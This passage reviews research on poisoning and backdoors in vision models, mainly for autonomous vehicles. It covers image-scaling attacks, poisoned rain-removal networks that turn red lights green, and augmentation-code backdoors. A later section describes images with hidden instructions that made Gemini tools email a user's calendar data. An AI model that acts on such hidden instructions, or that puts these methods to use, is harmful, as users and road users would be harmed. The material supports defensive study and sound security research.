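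Research on complete vehicles is scarce. In *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024) found 21 papers, out of an initial 9,748, that attacked a vehicle's deep-learning model and reported what the vehicle then did. They excluded papers that only tested a model on a dataset.

Only two of the 21 have summaries that describe poisoned training. In *Stop-and-go*, the attacker's car used a combination of speed and position to make a poisoned controller accelerate or slow down at the wrong moment in congested traffic, and the victim hit the car in front. In *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, a pattern on a billboard made a poisoned steering model turn right and leave the road. Both attacks need a trigger, although other drivers might reproduce the speeds and positions by chance.

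Two is probably an undercount, because the search ended in January 2024 and the selection excluded multimedia conferences, including the one where Han and colleagues published their work. Still, the count shows how little of the evidence on poisoning concerns whole vehicles.

The same review gives reasons to doubt that the rest of the car will reliably correct a model's mistakes. In tests it describes, evasion attacks hid objects from a car's detector but failed to affect its driving, largely because their designers had ignored how quickly the car could brake and steer and where its sensors sat. Researchers who accounted for these properties raised the success rate by about 70 per cent. Another team made a 3D-printed traffic cone that both the camera and the lidar system failed to recognise, and the car drove into it. These attacks did not involve poisoning, but a poisoner could presumably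 also choose errors that the other sensors won't catch.

Fernández Llorca and colleagues observe that end-to-end deep learning is becoming the predominant approach to planning. If one network turns sensor data directly into steering, as in Chen and colleagues' simulator, there are fewer separate steps at which to catch a mistake. A carmaker could still add an independent emergency brake, which would help against a missed obstacle but might not stop a sudden turn in time.

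### Which inputs were ordinary?

Most of these attacks need a trigger. Apart from attacks on preprocessing, such as a poisoned raindrop-removal network, the clear exception among the road experiments is one that added noise to training photographs of traffic signs, which made the model misread clean signs. In the backdoor experiments, the researchers supplied the trigger themselves, so their success rates do not measure how often it would appear in normal traffic.

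The table runs from inputs that are certainly ordinary to those that need an attacker at the scene.

| Attack | Where it ran | What causes the error | Can it happen on an ordinary input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on traffic-sign training images | Photographs | Nothing beyond a clean sign | Yes |
| Vanishing rider (Shuai and colleagues) | Video clips | An oncoming delivery rider in yellow | Yes in principle, but the tests used inserted riders |
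| Moving cars (Chen and colleagues) | Simulator | Two cars with a certain pattern of movement; a single overtaking car before the correction | Yes, if other drivers make the same movements |
| Graffiti and translation (Wang and colleagues) | Questions about camera images | Graffiti in view and a question in another language | Possibly, if a passenger asks such a question |
| Natural-looking mud or cones (Liao and colleagues) | Datasets and photographs from closed roads | Mud or a cone that resembles the trigger | Possibly, if real mud or cones look similar enough |
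| Pair of cones (Han and colleagues) | Dataset and two real vehicles | Two cones in a rare arrangement | Only by an unlikely accident |
| Billboards (Patel and colleagues) | Simulator | Animal pictures that no longer match the lights | Not shown; the lights are untouched, but the attacker changes the billboards |
| Sticker on a sign (Gu and colleagues) | Photographs, including one of a real marked sign | A small sticker or picture on a stop sign | No for the intended error, though accuracy on clean speed-limit signs also fell |

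## How can image resizing be attacked?

Unlike the attacks described so far, which change what a network learns, an image-scaling attack exploits the software that shrinks pictures before the network receives them. The attacker edits a large photograph of a sheep so that it still looks like a sheep to a person but shows a wolf when the software shrinks it. The network labels the image "wolf", which is correct for the picture it received.

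The model therefore works correctly, and retraining it on cleaner data would not help. The attacker has edited the input pixel by pixel, so it is not an ordinary input. Used against a finished system, this is an evasion attack, but it matters for poisoning because the same method can hide a poison from someone who checks the training images.

Xiao, Li and colleagues described an early version of the attack in *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2017), with human checks of training pictures in mind. They thought developers worried little about data poisoning partly because developers trusted people to spot mislabelled pictures by eye.

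### Why a few pixels are enough

The simplest way to shrink a picture is nearest-neighbour scaling, which copies one source pixel for each output pixel and ignores the rest. In the 2017 paper's example, a 4 × 4-pixel picture shrinks to 2 × 2. The result depends on only 4 of the 16 pixels, so the attacker can put anything in the other 12.

The share of pixels read is much smaller for a realistic picture. A 256 × 256 image has 65,536 pixels, and shrinking it to 32 × 32 leaves 1,024. Nearest-neighbour scaling reads only one source pixel for each of these, or 1.6 per cent of the original. Bilinear scaling, a common default, takes a weighted average of up to four neighbouring pixels for each output pixel, so it reads at most 4,096 pixels, or 6.25 per cent, unless the software also smooths the image.

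An 8 × 8 block of pixels in a pale sky, all with a brightness of 200 out of 255, becomes a single pixel in the small image, and the attacker wants that pixel to be dark, at 40. With nearest-neighbour scaling, the attacker darkens one pixel to 40, and the block's average brightness falls only from 200 to 197.5. With bilinear scaling that weighs four pixels equally, the attacker darkens those four to 40, and the average falls to 190. In both cases a person sees a pale sky with some fine speckle.

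If the software averaged all 64 pixels, the attacker would have to lower the block's average to 40, and a person would also see a dark patch.

### Finding the smallest change

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, automated the attack. Given a source image $S$ (the sheep) and a small target image $T$ (the wolf), their program looks for the smallest change $\Delta$ that makes the source shrink to the target:

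$$\min_{\Delta}\; \lVert\Delta\rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \text{scale}(S+\Delta) - T\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The quantity on the left is the sum of the squared pixel changes, which the program keeps low so that the large picture still looks like a sheep. The condition on the right requires every pixel of the shrunken picture to be within $\varepsilon$ of the corresponding pixel of the wolf. Xiao and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 1 per cent of the brightness range, or about 2.5 levels. Every altered pixel must also stay between 0 and 255.

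This is far easier than the two-level problem of targeted poisoning, where the attacker has to predict the outcome of a whole training run. Resizing is fixed arithmetic. The common libraries shrink a picture first in one direction and then in the other, so the whole operation is a product of matrices:

$$\text{scale}(X) = L\,X\,R$$

$L$ and $R$ contain the weights that the scaling method gives to each pixel, so the program can solve the problem one column or row at a time. These formulas don't involve the network, so an attacker needs to know the scaling method and the output size, but not the training data or the model. The same altered picture works on any model that uses the same resizing step.

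The attack works poorly if the large image is only slightly bigger than the small one, because there are too few unread pixels to keep the sheep looking like a sheep. Hiding a black target in a white source also works poorly, because it leaves dark dots that people notice. Cropping or blurring the picture before resizing disrupts the attack too, although an attacker who knows about these steps can often allow for them.

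### Which systems the attack fooled

Xiao and colleagues first attacked image classifiers on their own computers, using the resizing functions of three popular frameworks, Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch. They hid a wolf in a picture of a sheep, and the attack worked on the default resizing method in all three. It also worked on bicubic scaling, which computes each output pixel from 16 input pixels and which they had suggested in 2017 as more robust.

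They then tried four commercial image-recognition services, from Microsoft Azure, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent, without knowing how any of them resized pictures. Few image sizes and resizing methods are in common use, so they could infer a service's settings in a few minutes with 150 test images. For the main test, they hid a picture of a sheep in each of 935 photographs of other things. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent gave "sheep" or "goat" as the top answer every time. Azure tagged more than 60 per cent of the images as sheep with a confidence above 0.9.

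These figures measure the services' answers, not whether a person would have missed the sheep. Some people probably would have seen it, because shrinking the photographs from 800 × 600 to 224 × 224 pixels reduced their height by a factor of only 2.7, and in later tests with human viewers the attack was hard to see mainly at factors above 5.

Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent confirmed the problem and began fixing it. Microsoft acknowledged it and discussed possible solutions with the researchers.

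None of these experiments involved a car. But Xiao and colleagues point out that Nvidia's sample self-driving models take images of 200 × 66 pixels, while the cameras Nvidia recommended produced frames of up to 1928 × 1208. Software that shrank the largest frame in one bilinear step without smoothing would read at most 2.3 per cent of its pixels.

Getting the altered pixels into the frame would be harder. An attacker who puts an object in front of the lens has very little control over individual pixels, and the 2017 paper calls an attack from the physical world "challenging but not impossible". Someone who had taken over the camera could alter the pixels easily, but could also just send the network a false picture. The scaling attack would then help mainly by making the full-size footage look normal to anyone who reviewed it.

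### The root cause, and how the libraries differ

*Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein and colleagues, 2020) traced the weakness to how downsampling and convolution interact. Downsampling takes a sample every few pixels, and convolution computes each sample as a weighted average over a small window of pixels. If the step between samples is longer than the window is wide, the software never reads the pixels in the gaps between windows.

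Let $\beta$ be the step, which is 8 when 256 pixels become 32, and let $\sigma$ be the width of the window. The share $r$ of pixels that affect the result then has an upper limit:

$$r \le \frac{\sigma_h\,\sigma_v}{\beta_h\,\beta_v}$$

Here $h$ and $v$ stand for horizontal and vertical. Engineers call the resulting error aliasing. It also occurs in films, where a wheel can seem to turn backwards because the camera takes too few pictures per second. In an image-scaling attack, the attacker designs the false image that aliasing produces.

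Quiring and colleagues read the source code of three widely used libraries to find the width of each window. Applied to the example of 256 pixels shrinking to 32, their findings give these limits:

| Scaling method | Window in OpenCV 4.1 and TensorFlow 1.14 | Share of pixels read, at most | Window in Pillow 6.0 | Share of pixels read, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 pixel | 1.6% | 1 pixel | 1.6% |
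| Bilinear | 2 pixels | 6.25% | 16 pixels | 100% |
| Bicubic | 4 pixels | 25% | 32 pixels | 100% |
| Area | 8 pixels | 100% | 8 pixels | 100% |

In OpenCV and TensorFlow, the bilinear and bicubic windows had a fixed width, so shrinking a picture further left wider gaps between them. In Pillow, the windows grew with the step, which is what "smoothing" or "antialiasing" means here. The exception was nearest-neighbour scaling, Pillow's default at the time. Programmers who called Pillow through PyTorch, another deep-learning framework, got the much safer bilinear scaling by default.

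Some defaults have improved since then. Pillow switched its default from nearest-neighbour to bicubic resizing, according to its *7.0.0 (2020-01-02)* release notes. Since version 0.17, PyTorch's vision library has smoothed images by default during bilinear and bicubic resizing. Earlier versions did this for Pillow images but not for images stored as PyTorch tensors.

Smoothing is still optional in TensorFlow, whose version 2.0 documentation gives bilinear scaling with antialiasing switched off as the default. *Resize images to size using the specified interpolation method*, a reference page for version 3 of Keras, a library often used with TensorFlow, gives the same default. OpenCV's *Geometric Image Transformations* still lists nearest-neighbour and bilinear scaling among its methods. A developer who keeps the default settings can therefore end up with a vulnerable resizing step.

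### Making the hidden picture visible or removing it

An attacker can still produce a wolf when the scaling method reads every pixel, but must change so much of the large picture that the wolf shows there too. Quiring and colleagues tested this with 600 source photographs from ImageNet, shrunk by factors between 2 and 10. They counted the classifier as fooled if its top five guesses for the shrunken image included any of its top five for the target. By that measure, the attack worked almost every time on nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic scaling in all three libraries. The lowest rate was 87 per cent, for Pillow's bilinear method.

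They then asked 36 people what they saw in samples of the altered images. The participants missed most of the hidden pictures for OpenCV and TensorFlow at factors above 5, but always spotted the hidden picture for Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods.

Area scaling, which averages all the pixels in a block with equal weight, also resisted attack. Quiring and colleagues designed two new attacks for it. Both always produced the intended class, but only by overwriting much of the source, and the target was visible in every image. One attack was designed to alter as few pixels as possible, but it still typically had to change about half of them. The target was visible even when the attacks used the 100 most similar pairs of images.

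Area scaling still includes the attacker's pixels in the average, however, and the faint traces they leave have sometimes made the classifier get the original picture wrong.

To restore the original, Quiring and colleagues proposed a filter that runs before resizing. It finds the pixels that the scaling method will read and replaces each one with the median of its neighbours, leaving out neighbours that the method will also read. In the pale sky, the dark pixel's neighbours all have a brightness of 200, so the filter sets that pixel back to 200. To change the median, an attacker would have to alter about half of the pixels in the surrounding window.

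With this filter, no attack image fooled the classifier, which gave the original answer for at least 99.6 per cent of the attack images. The filter left the classifier's answers unchanged on at least 98.9 per cent of unaltered images. A faster version, which picks a random neighbour instead of the median, also blocked every attack, but the classifier then gave the original answer only 88 to 98 per cent of the time.

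Quiring and colleagues also tested attacks adapted to the median filter. These began to succeed only when the attacker could change about 40 per cent of the pixels in each window, and even changing 20 per cent left clear traces. The filter takes longer than plain resizing, but the classifier took almost ten times as long as the filter to process an image.

As Xiao and colleagues mention in both papers, a system with a fixed camera can simply reject any image that is not already the size the network expects. A website that accepts photographs from the public can't do this.

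### Detecting an altered picture

Some developers would rather reject a suspicious picture than repair it. *Decamouflage* (Kim, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector that uses three checks. The first shrinks the picture, enlarges it again and compares the result with the original. An ordinary photograph comes back slightly blurred, but in the sky example the pale block shrinks to a pixel with a brightness of 40 and comes back as a dark square.

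The second check replaces each pixel with the darkest one nearby, which tends to bring out the hidden picture. The third breaks the image into waves of different frequencies and looks for the pattern that the altered pixels leave, much as investigators look for secret messages hidden in image files.

Kim and colleagues set the detector's thresholds on one collection of photographs and tested it on another, using attack images made with the 2019 team's code. When they knew the attack method in advance, the detector was right 99.9 per cent of the time. It accepted 0.2 per cent of the attack images and rejected almost no clean ones. Without that knowledge, its accuracy was 99.8 per cent.

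Checking an image took up to 174 milliseconds on average on an ordinary desktop computer, which is fast enough for photographs uploaded to a website. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces a frame every 33 milliseconds, so a car would need faster hardware or have to check only some frames.

In 2019, Xiao and colleagues proposed a simpler test, which compares an image's mix of brightness levels before and after resizing. In one example, the similarity was 0.96 for an ordinary picture and 0.50 for an attack image. Kim and colleagues found the test unreliable. They also write, incorrectly, that Xiao's team proposed it without running experiments. Xiao's team tested it on three attack images for each of its 935 photographs and found that it worked "in most cases". But an attacker can choose a source and a target with similar brightness, so good average results are weak evidence that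 the test would catch a careful attack.

### Hidden text in current assistants

Newer models that handle both text and images are less tied to a single input size, but the software around them often still shrinks large uploads. In August 2025, the security firm Trail of Bits showed in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* that an attacker could hide written instructions in an image so that they became readable only after the software shrank it.

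The attack worked on the web, programming and command-line interfaces of Google's Gemini. It also worked on Google's Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, another company's assistant. In the most serious demonstration, a user gave the command-line tool a harmless-looking picture, and the tool emailed data from the user's calendar to the attacker. The tool's connection to other apps was set to approve every action without asking the user.

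Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploaded images instead of shrinking them. If an application has to shrink images, the firm recommends showing users the version that the model will receive. It considers it more important to require the user's confirmation before text inside an image can start a sensitive action. It advises against relying on whichever scaling method seems least vulnerable.

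Zeeshan and Satti (2025), in *Chameleon*, went further and adjusted each picture according to the model's replies. They report success rates of 87 and 91 per cent for two versions of the attack on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but 84.5 per cent in their summary. These results are weak evidence of how often such attacks work because they come from only 20 images and one model.

A larger study shows how much depends on the amount of shrinking. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, used an image generator to work text into busy scenes such as foliage and woven cloth. They counted a success when a model failed to read the text at 512 × 512 pixels but read it in a smaller copy. Over 300 images and four commercial models, the average results were:

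| Size of the smaller copy | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 58.75% |
| 128 × 128 | 17.68% |
| 224 × 224 | 6.85% |
| 336 × 336 | 5.60% |

Zhao and colleagues made the smaller copies themselves and don't assume that commercial services shrink pictures to 64 × 64. At 224 × 224, the input size of many classifiers, the text rarely appeared. Models that did read the text seldom acted on it. In tests where two AI agents browsed web pages containing the images, the agents took a harmful action about 4 per cent of the time, compared with about 2 per cent in the baseline tests.

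Area scaling and a median filter, which had worked well against the older attack, made almost no difference against this one. In a separate test, the success rate was 68 per cent without a defence and 67 per cent with either of them. This is probably because the letters are broad patterns of light and dark across the whole picture, so the attack does not depend on a few sampled pixels. Fine texture obscures the letters at full size, and averaging removes the texture but keeps the letters.

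Comparing a picture at different sizes worked better. Zhao and colleagues' detector, ScaleGuard, has a model read the full-size picture and nine smaller versions, and rejects the picture if text consistently appears only in the smaller ones. It lowered the attack's success rate from 61.4 to 24.3 per cent and rejected none of 70 clean images. Against an attacker who had adapted to the detector, the rate fell from 42.5 to 15.0 per cent. Reading each picture ten times could be slow, and the researchers did not report how long it took.

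### Different pictures that become identical

Resizing can also erase a difference that matters. In *Certified Interface Aliases*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) made pairs of pictures that look different at full size but are identical, bit for bit, once the software shrinks them. In one pair, one picture contains three marks and the other contains two. A model that has to count the marks receives the same data for both, so if it always gives the same answer to the same input, it must get at least one of them wrong.

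Area scaling, which averages neighbouring pixels, makes it hard to hide a picture of a wolf in a picture of a sheep, but it still loses details that a person can see. For example, two neighbouring pixels with brightnesses of 100 and 100 have the same average as two with 80 and 120. Bicubic scaling also loses details. When it shrinks a picture by a factor of 2, Cakiroglu and colleagues found that changing four neighbouring columns in the proportions 1, −3, 3 and −1 doesn't change the small picture.

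Researchers examined 20 resizing configurations used with vision-language models. In 17 of them, all with whole-number shrinking factors, their method could produce pairs of images that become identical after resizing. They proved that the method could not do this in the other three, whose factors were not whole numbers. They built 45 pairs for three models, and all were identical after resizing.

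Cakiroglu and colleagues designed the pairs to test whether a system can detect when its input lacks the detail it needs, so they did not measure how well the method works as an attack. Natural photographs seldom have exactly the size the method requires. Even after the researchers resized 200 benchmark images to fit, the method produced only 48 identical pairs, and the marks were clearly legible in only 8 of those. The method does not work on a system that passes pictures to the model at their original resolution.

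## What happens when the preprocessing step itself has been poisoned?

Resizing follows a fixed formula, so an attacker can exploit it but can't poison it through training data. Other preprocessing steps use neural networks that learn from examples, such as those that remove raindrops, reduce noise or enlarge small pictures (super-resolution). A poisoned preprocessing network can change what a picture shows before the recognition network receives it, so the recognition network may give the wrong answer even if it has not been poisoned itself.

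In *Poisoning Attack on Deep Generative Models in Autonomous Driving*, Ding, Tian and colleagues poisoned networks of the kind that could clean a car's camera images. They presented the work in 2019 as *Trojan Attack on Deep Generative Models in Autonomous Driving*. In one version of the attack, the camera photographs a real red light that nobody has tampered with, and the rain-removal network turns the light green in the image.

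### How a rain remover learns to change traffic lights

A rain-removal network learns from pairs of photographs of the same scene, one with raindrops and one without. Training adjusts the network until its output for the rainy photograph is close to the dry one. The dry photograph is therefore the training target, as a label is for a classifier.

In some training pairs, the attacker pastes a red traffic light into the rainy photograph and a green one at the same spot in the dry photograph. To do well on these pairs, the network has to remove the raindrops and also turn red lights green. The two tasks hardly conflict, because they mostly involve different pixels. In the main experiment, the pasted lights covered about 0.1 per cent of the pixels in the training set.

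Ding and colleagues poisoned 6.25 per cent of the training pairs for DeRaindrop Net, a published rain remover, with five lights in each poisoned pair. In a separate run they pasted in speed-limit signs that changed from 30 to 80 km/h. They also poisoned 20 per cent of the pairs for RCAN, a super-resolution network. The attacker finds a suitable amount of poison by repeatedly training the network, checking the result and adjusting the amount, which requires a copy of the network's design and some computing power.

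For testing, they used lights and signs photographed by vehicle cameras, from different datasets. The networks had learned from pasted lights and now had to change real ones. Ding and colleagues measured how far each object moved towards the false one:

$$\Delta = \frac{S_{\text{out}} - S_{\text{in}}}{S_{\text{out}}}$$

Here $S_{\text{in}}$ is the similarity between the original object and the false one, and $S_{\text{out}}$ is the similarity after the network has processed the picture. Both are measured with SSIM, a standard score that is 1 for identical images. If a red light's similarity to the green one rises from 0.3 to 0.9, the shift is 67 per cent.

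| Network and hidden change | Trigger needed? | Pairs poisoned | Shift towards the false object | Loss of normal image quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain removal, red light to green | No | 6.25% | 65.6% | 0.66% |
| Rain removal, 30 sign to 80 | No | 6.25% | 9.5% | 0.73% |
| Rain removal, traffic light | Yes | 6.25% | 61.5% | 1.56% |
| Super-resolution, traffic light | No | 20% | 63.8% | 0.13% |
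| Super-resolution, traffic sign | No | 20% | 7.4% | 0.08% |
| Super-resolution, traffic sign | Yes | 20% | 5.4% | 0.18% |

The last column uses PSNR, another standard measure, which is based on the differences between pixels. By SSIM, the losses were smaller still.

For the traffic lights, similarity to the false light rose by a factor of 2.6 to 2.9. The similarity score changed much less for the signs, probably because a 30 sign and an 80 sign already look alike, differing in one digit. A small shift could therefore be enough to change the number, but the score doesn't measure whether anyone would read the result as 80. Ding and colleagues print examples of altered lights and signs but do not report how often the change succeeded.

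A developer who checked only the quality of the cleaned pictures would have little reason to suspect anything. Testing the rain remover together with a traffic-light recogniser would be a much better check, because the version without a trigger is meant to change every red light in the pictures it processes.

### Limiting the attack to some scenes

Ding and colleagues added a trigger to get past such tests. In half of the poisoned pairs, a cartoon pattern appeared next to the traffic light, and the light changed colour between the two photographs. The other half contained a light but no pattern, and the light stayed the same. The network needs both kinds of example to learn to change the light only when the pattern is present.

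Someone has to put up the cartoon pattern, so the input that causes the error is no longer ordinary. But Ding and colleagues also suggest, though they did not test, a street sign reading "1st Ave" as a trigger. Such signs are already in place, so a network with that backdoor would misrepresent the traffic lights on one street to every car that drove past.

Another experiment targeted the light at one particular location, such as a single junction, without using a trigger. Each poisoned pair therefore needed only one pasted light, and the researchers used a program that predicts where people look to find an inconspicuous place for it. With 10 per cent of the pairs poisoned, the shift towards the false light was 64 per cent, about as large as before. The attack would be very hard to find if the network left all other lights unchanged, but the researchers give no results for lights elsewhere.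 They also did not test whether people checking the dataset would overlook the pasted lights.

### Why pruning and clustering failed

Ding and colleagues tried two defences designed for classifiers. One of them, fine-pruning, removes neurons that stay inactive on clean data and then retrains the network on clean examples. In a classifier, those neurons are often the ones that respond to a backdoor.

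Pruning the rain remover made its normal output worse and did not restore the red light, which the network now turned black instead of green. Ding and colleagues don't explain this, but turning a red light green probably involves both removing the red and adding green. Pruning may have removed neurons needed to add green while leaving those that removed the red. Retraining would correct this only if the clean pairs included enough red lights for the network to learn to copy them. A driving system might be more cautious at a dead traffic light than at a green one, but it would still miss the red light.

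The other defence, activation clustering, records the output of a late layer for each training example and sorts the examples into two groups. A poisoned image in a classifier's training set often stands out because the network uses different features to label it than it uses for the other images in that class. The defender hopes to find all the poisoned examples in one group.

With the poisoned image-cleaning data, each group contained about half of the poisons. A classifier's late layers hold a short summary of the picture, and a poison has to change this summary noticeably to change the label. An image-cleaning network has to keep enough information to rebuild the whole picture, so altering one light changes that information little compared with the differences between scenes. The method also needed 40 gigabytes of memory for only 800 pairs.

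### Do the altered pictures fool a sound recogniser?

Ding and colleagues did not test the altered pictures on a recogniser or on a full driving system on the road. A light altered to look clearly green would presumably fool a traffic-light recogniser, but a half-changed one might not. The researchers left the effect of a car's other sensors to future work.

In *I2I Backdoor*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested unpoisoned image recognisers on the output of poisoned networks that remove noise from photographs. When the input contains a trigger, the poisoned network cleans the picture but adds a faint universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern that makes a classifier misread most of the pictures it is added to. The poisoned network therefore produces an evasion attack on whatever recogniser comes next.

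The attacker doesn't need to know which recogniser will receive the cleaned pictures. Jiang and colleagues computed the pattern on one classifier and tested it on three others, which misread 72 to 86 per cent of the triggered pictures. The attack didn't cause all of these errors, since the same three classifiers misread 28 to 37 per cent of the cleaned pictures without the trigger. In a similar test, an attack meant to make object detectors report objects that weren't there succeeded 68 to 87 per cent of the time.

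In this attack, the attacker controls the whole training process and must also add the trigger, another faint pattern, to each input. In a simpler version, the trigger makes the network replace the photograph with an unrelated picture. This backdoor still worked after 50 more passes of training on clean images.

*BadSR* (Guo, Wen and colleagues, 2025) poisoned 10 per cent of the training pairs for five super-resolution networks, and needed control of only the training data. If an attacker used Jiang and colleagues' unrelated picture as the "sharp" half of a training pair, anyone who opened the file could notice. Guo and colleagues instead make small changes to the real sharp image so that it resembles the attacker's chosen picture in feature space. They describe the altered image as almost identical to the original, but its SSIM score of 0.69 suggests that a careful checker might notice a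 difference.

When the input contained the trigger, unpoisoned classifiers misread 67 to 79 per cent of the enlarged pictures, and object detectors failed on 62 to 70 per cent. The poisoned preprocessing also caused unintended errors on ordinary pictures without the trigger. Classifiers were 1.4 to 4.3 percentage points less accurate on these pictures when a poisoned network enlarged them than when a clean one did.

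Some super-resolution networks take detail from a second, sharper reference photograph. *BadRefSR* (2025) describes a backdoor whose trigger is in the reference, so the attacker has to tamper with the reference photograph at test time.

A camera's image processor turns raw sensor data into a picture. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) reports attacks on the processors and lenses of automotive cameras that produced the attacker's chosen answer more than 90 per cent of the time. These are evasion attacks, not poisoning. But they can work on one camera and fail on another that uses the same classifier, so the processing before recognition can determine whether an attack succeeds.

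The recent vanishing-rider attack by Shuai and colleagues also misleads an unpoisoned network by poisoning the one before it. The rider vanished and the planner chose an unsafe path in 86.2 per cent of cases when the rider was in all four input frames, but in only 64.8 per cent when the rider could be missing from some of them.

### Backdoors in augmentation code

Developers augment training images with changes such as random flips and crops, rotation, blurring and blending. Many download the code for this and never read it. Rance, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Augmentation Backdoors*, showed that malicious augmentation code can plant a backdoor even when the stored dataset is clean. Checking the image files before training would not help, because the code creates the poisoned images during training.

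A poisoned rain remover has to run in the car, but the malicious code here doesn't, because the recognition network has already learned the backdoor by the time it is installed.

The simplest attack uses an ordinary transformation as the trigger. For example, the code rotates some training images by 45 degrees and changes their labels to the attacker's class. On CIFAR-10, the trained network then assigned every rotated test image to that class, and its accuracy on normal images did not fall. Blurring the images worked just as well. An out-of-focus camera also blurs images, so a blur backdoor might cause errors on ordinary inputs, although Rance and colleagues tested only digitally added blur.

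Anyone who looked at the augmented images would notice the wrong labels. Another version hides the attack in an image generator, which developers can use to make new examples of a class. Given a handwritten 1, the malicious generator sometimes draws a 0 with a trigger pattern, and the code keeps the label "1". The classifier therefore learns to read any 0 with the pattern as a 1.

Rance and colleagues call this a clean-label attack because the code never changes a label. That is a loose use of the term, since a person would see a picture of a 0 labeled "1". The backdoor is in the generator's weights, so reading the code would not reveal it. But accuracy on clean images fell by 16 to 58 percentage points, which should make most developers suspicious.

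The stealthiest version alters AugMix, a routine that blends several transformed copies of an image in random proportions. The malicious code sets the proportions so that training on the blended images shifts the network's parameters in nearly the same direction as training on openly poisoned images would. This resembles gradient matching, but normal AugMix could have produced every image, and every label is correct.

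To choose the proportions, the code trains a second network alongside the victim's. In the test, after the victim's network had trained normally for ten passes through CIFAR-10, ten malicious batches of 128 images were enough to make it give the attacker's answer on 95.8 per cent of images with the trigger. Its accuracy on clean images was 79.1 per cent, compared with 83.8 per cent without the attack. The extra calculations slow training noticeably, and a careful reader of the code could find them.

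#### Poisoned pictures from an image generator

Developers with few photographs increasingly use large image generators to make more. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) poisoned this process using the widely used generator Stable Diffusion. They made four new pictures from each original and hid a trigger in some of the new pictures in the attacker's chosen class, all of which were correctly labelled. The poisoned pictures made up 20 per cent of that class's training images, or about 2 per cent of the whole training set if it has ten equal classes.

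The attack succeeded 71.7 per cent of the time on average over six datasets, and accuracy on clean images hardly changed. The success rate was 98.3 per cent on a small version of CIFAR-10 but 39.9 per cent on a set of 196 car types. Xiang and colleagues also asked 20 people to pick the poisoned picture out of sets of five. They chose wrongly 80.2 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing.

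Older clean-label backdoors worked poorly on generated pictures. COMBAT, for example, succeeded 22.7 per cent of the time with ordinary training photographs and 7.9 per cent with generated ones. Xiang and colleagues got better results by changing the generator's internal representation of a picture instead of its pixels. To activate the backdoor, the attacker apparently has to alter the test picture the same way, which would be difficult with live images from a car's camera.

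## How do data poisoning and preprocessing attacks combine, and how do they differ?

An attacker can use an image-scaling attack to hide poisoned training images. A person who checks the stored files sees normal-looking pictures, but the network learns from the shrunken versions, which contain the altered content.

This combination suits an attack on cars because individual pixels in a live camera frame are very hard to control, while a data vendor can easily edit stored training files. Once a network has learned from the edited files, nobody has to tamper with the camera's pictures.

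Quiring and Rieck (2020), in *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, tested the combination on CIFAR-10. They enlarged its 32 × 32 images to 256 × 256 to stand in for real photographs, then shrank them with TensorFlow's default bilinear method as input to a small network.

### Hiding a trigger

The backdoor version copied the method of the yellow-sticker attack on stop signs. Quiring and Rieck put a black square in the lower-left corner of some training pictures and changed their labels to the attacker's class. On average over ten target classes, changing 5 per cent of the training data made the attack succeed almost every time and hardly affected accuracy on unmarked pictures. Hiding the square with a scaling attack did not lower the success rate, whether they hid it only in the test pictures or in the training pictures too.

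The square still left some noise in the corner of the large picture, because black contrasts sharply with most backgrounds. Quiring and Rieck judged that a quick check would probably miss it, but they did not test this on people. The wrong label is a more obvious clue, since hiding the square still leaves a ship labelled "dog".

An attacker can get around this by hiding one whole picture inside another. Kim and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition system. The attacker photographs several people in black-framed glasses and hides each photograph in a picture of the system's administrator, so the label "administrator" looks right. Resizing reveals the hidden photographs, and the network learns to identify anyone in such glasses as the administrator.

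The same trick could make the simplest targeted attack practical again. That attack adds the photograph the attacker wants misclassified to the training set with the wrong label. An attacker could disguise a photograph of a stop sign so that it looks like a speed-limit sign until preprocessing reveals the stop sign. A human checker would then label it "speed limit", so the attacker wouldn't have to supply the wrong label.

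### Hiding the target photograph

Quiring and Rieck also tried the targeted attack of Shafahi and colleagues, which blends a faint copy of the target into correctly labelled pictures of another class. They used a 30 per cent blend, hidden so that the target appeared only in the shrunken pictures. After training, the attacker submits the target photograph unchanged.

The experiment used 50 random pairs of classes, with one target for each pair, and varied the number of poisoned images. Hiding the blend lowered the attack's success rate only slightly.

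This removes a weakness of the original attack, whose poisoned images did not always look clean. Quiring and Rieck could not see the blended target in the large pictures, even on close inspection. A faint change spread over the whole picture becomes imperceptible noise, so it is easier to hide from a person than a black square.

The experiment was limited to one network and to tiny pictures that the researchers had enlarged. The attacker also knew the scaling method and the network's input size, which is realistic for an insider but less so for a stranger who posts pictures on the web.

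Later work suggests that an outsider could often carry out the attack without knowing the exact scaling method. Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023), in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, point out that OpenCV and TensorFlow in effect use nearest-neighbour scaling when they shrink a picture by an odd whole-number factor, so an attacker who chooses the picture's size may not need to know the method. Han and colleagues suggest making separate poisons for each common method, since the ones that don't match should do no harm.

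### Detecting a hidden poison

Quiring and Rieck tested two detectors that Xiao and colleagues had proposed in 2019. One, the histogram method, compares brightness levels, and Kim and colleagues had found it unreliable. The other, colour scattering, compares the average distance of the pixels at each brightness level from the centre of the picture.

Neither the histogram method nor colour scattering could reliably detect the hidden black square, because it covers too little of the picture to change either measure much. The blended poisons were easier to detect. When the detectors were set to wrongly flag 1 per cent of clean pictures, the histogram method caught 94.5 per cent of the poisons and colour scattering caught 48.2 per cent. An attack adapted to these detectors lowered both rates considerably.

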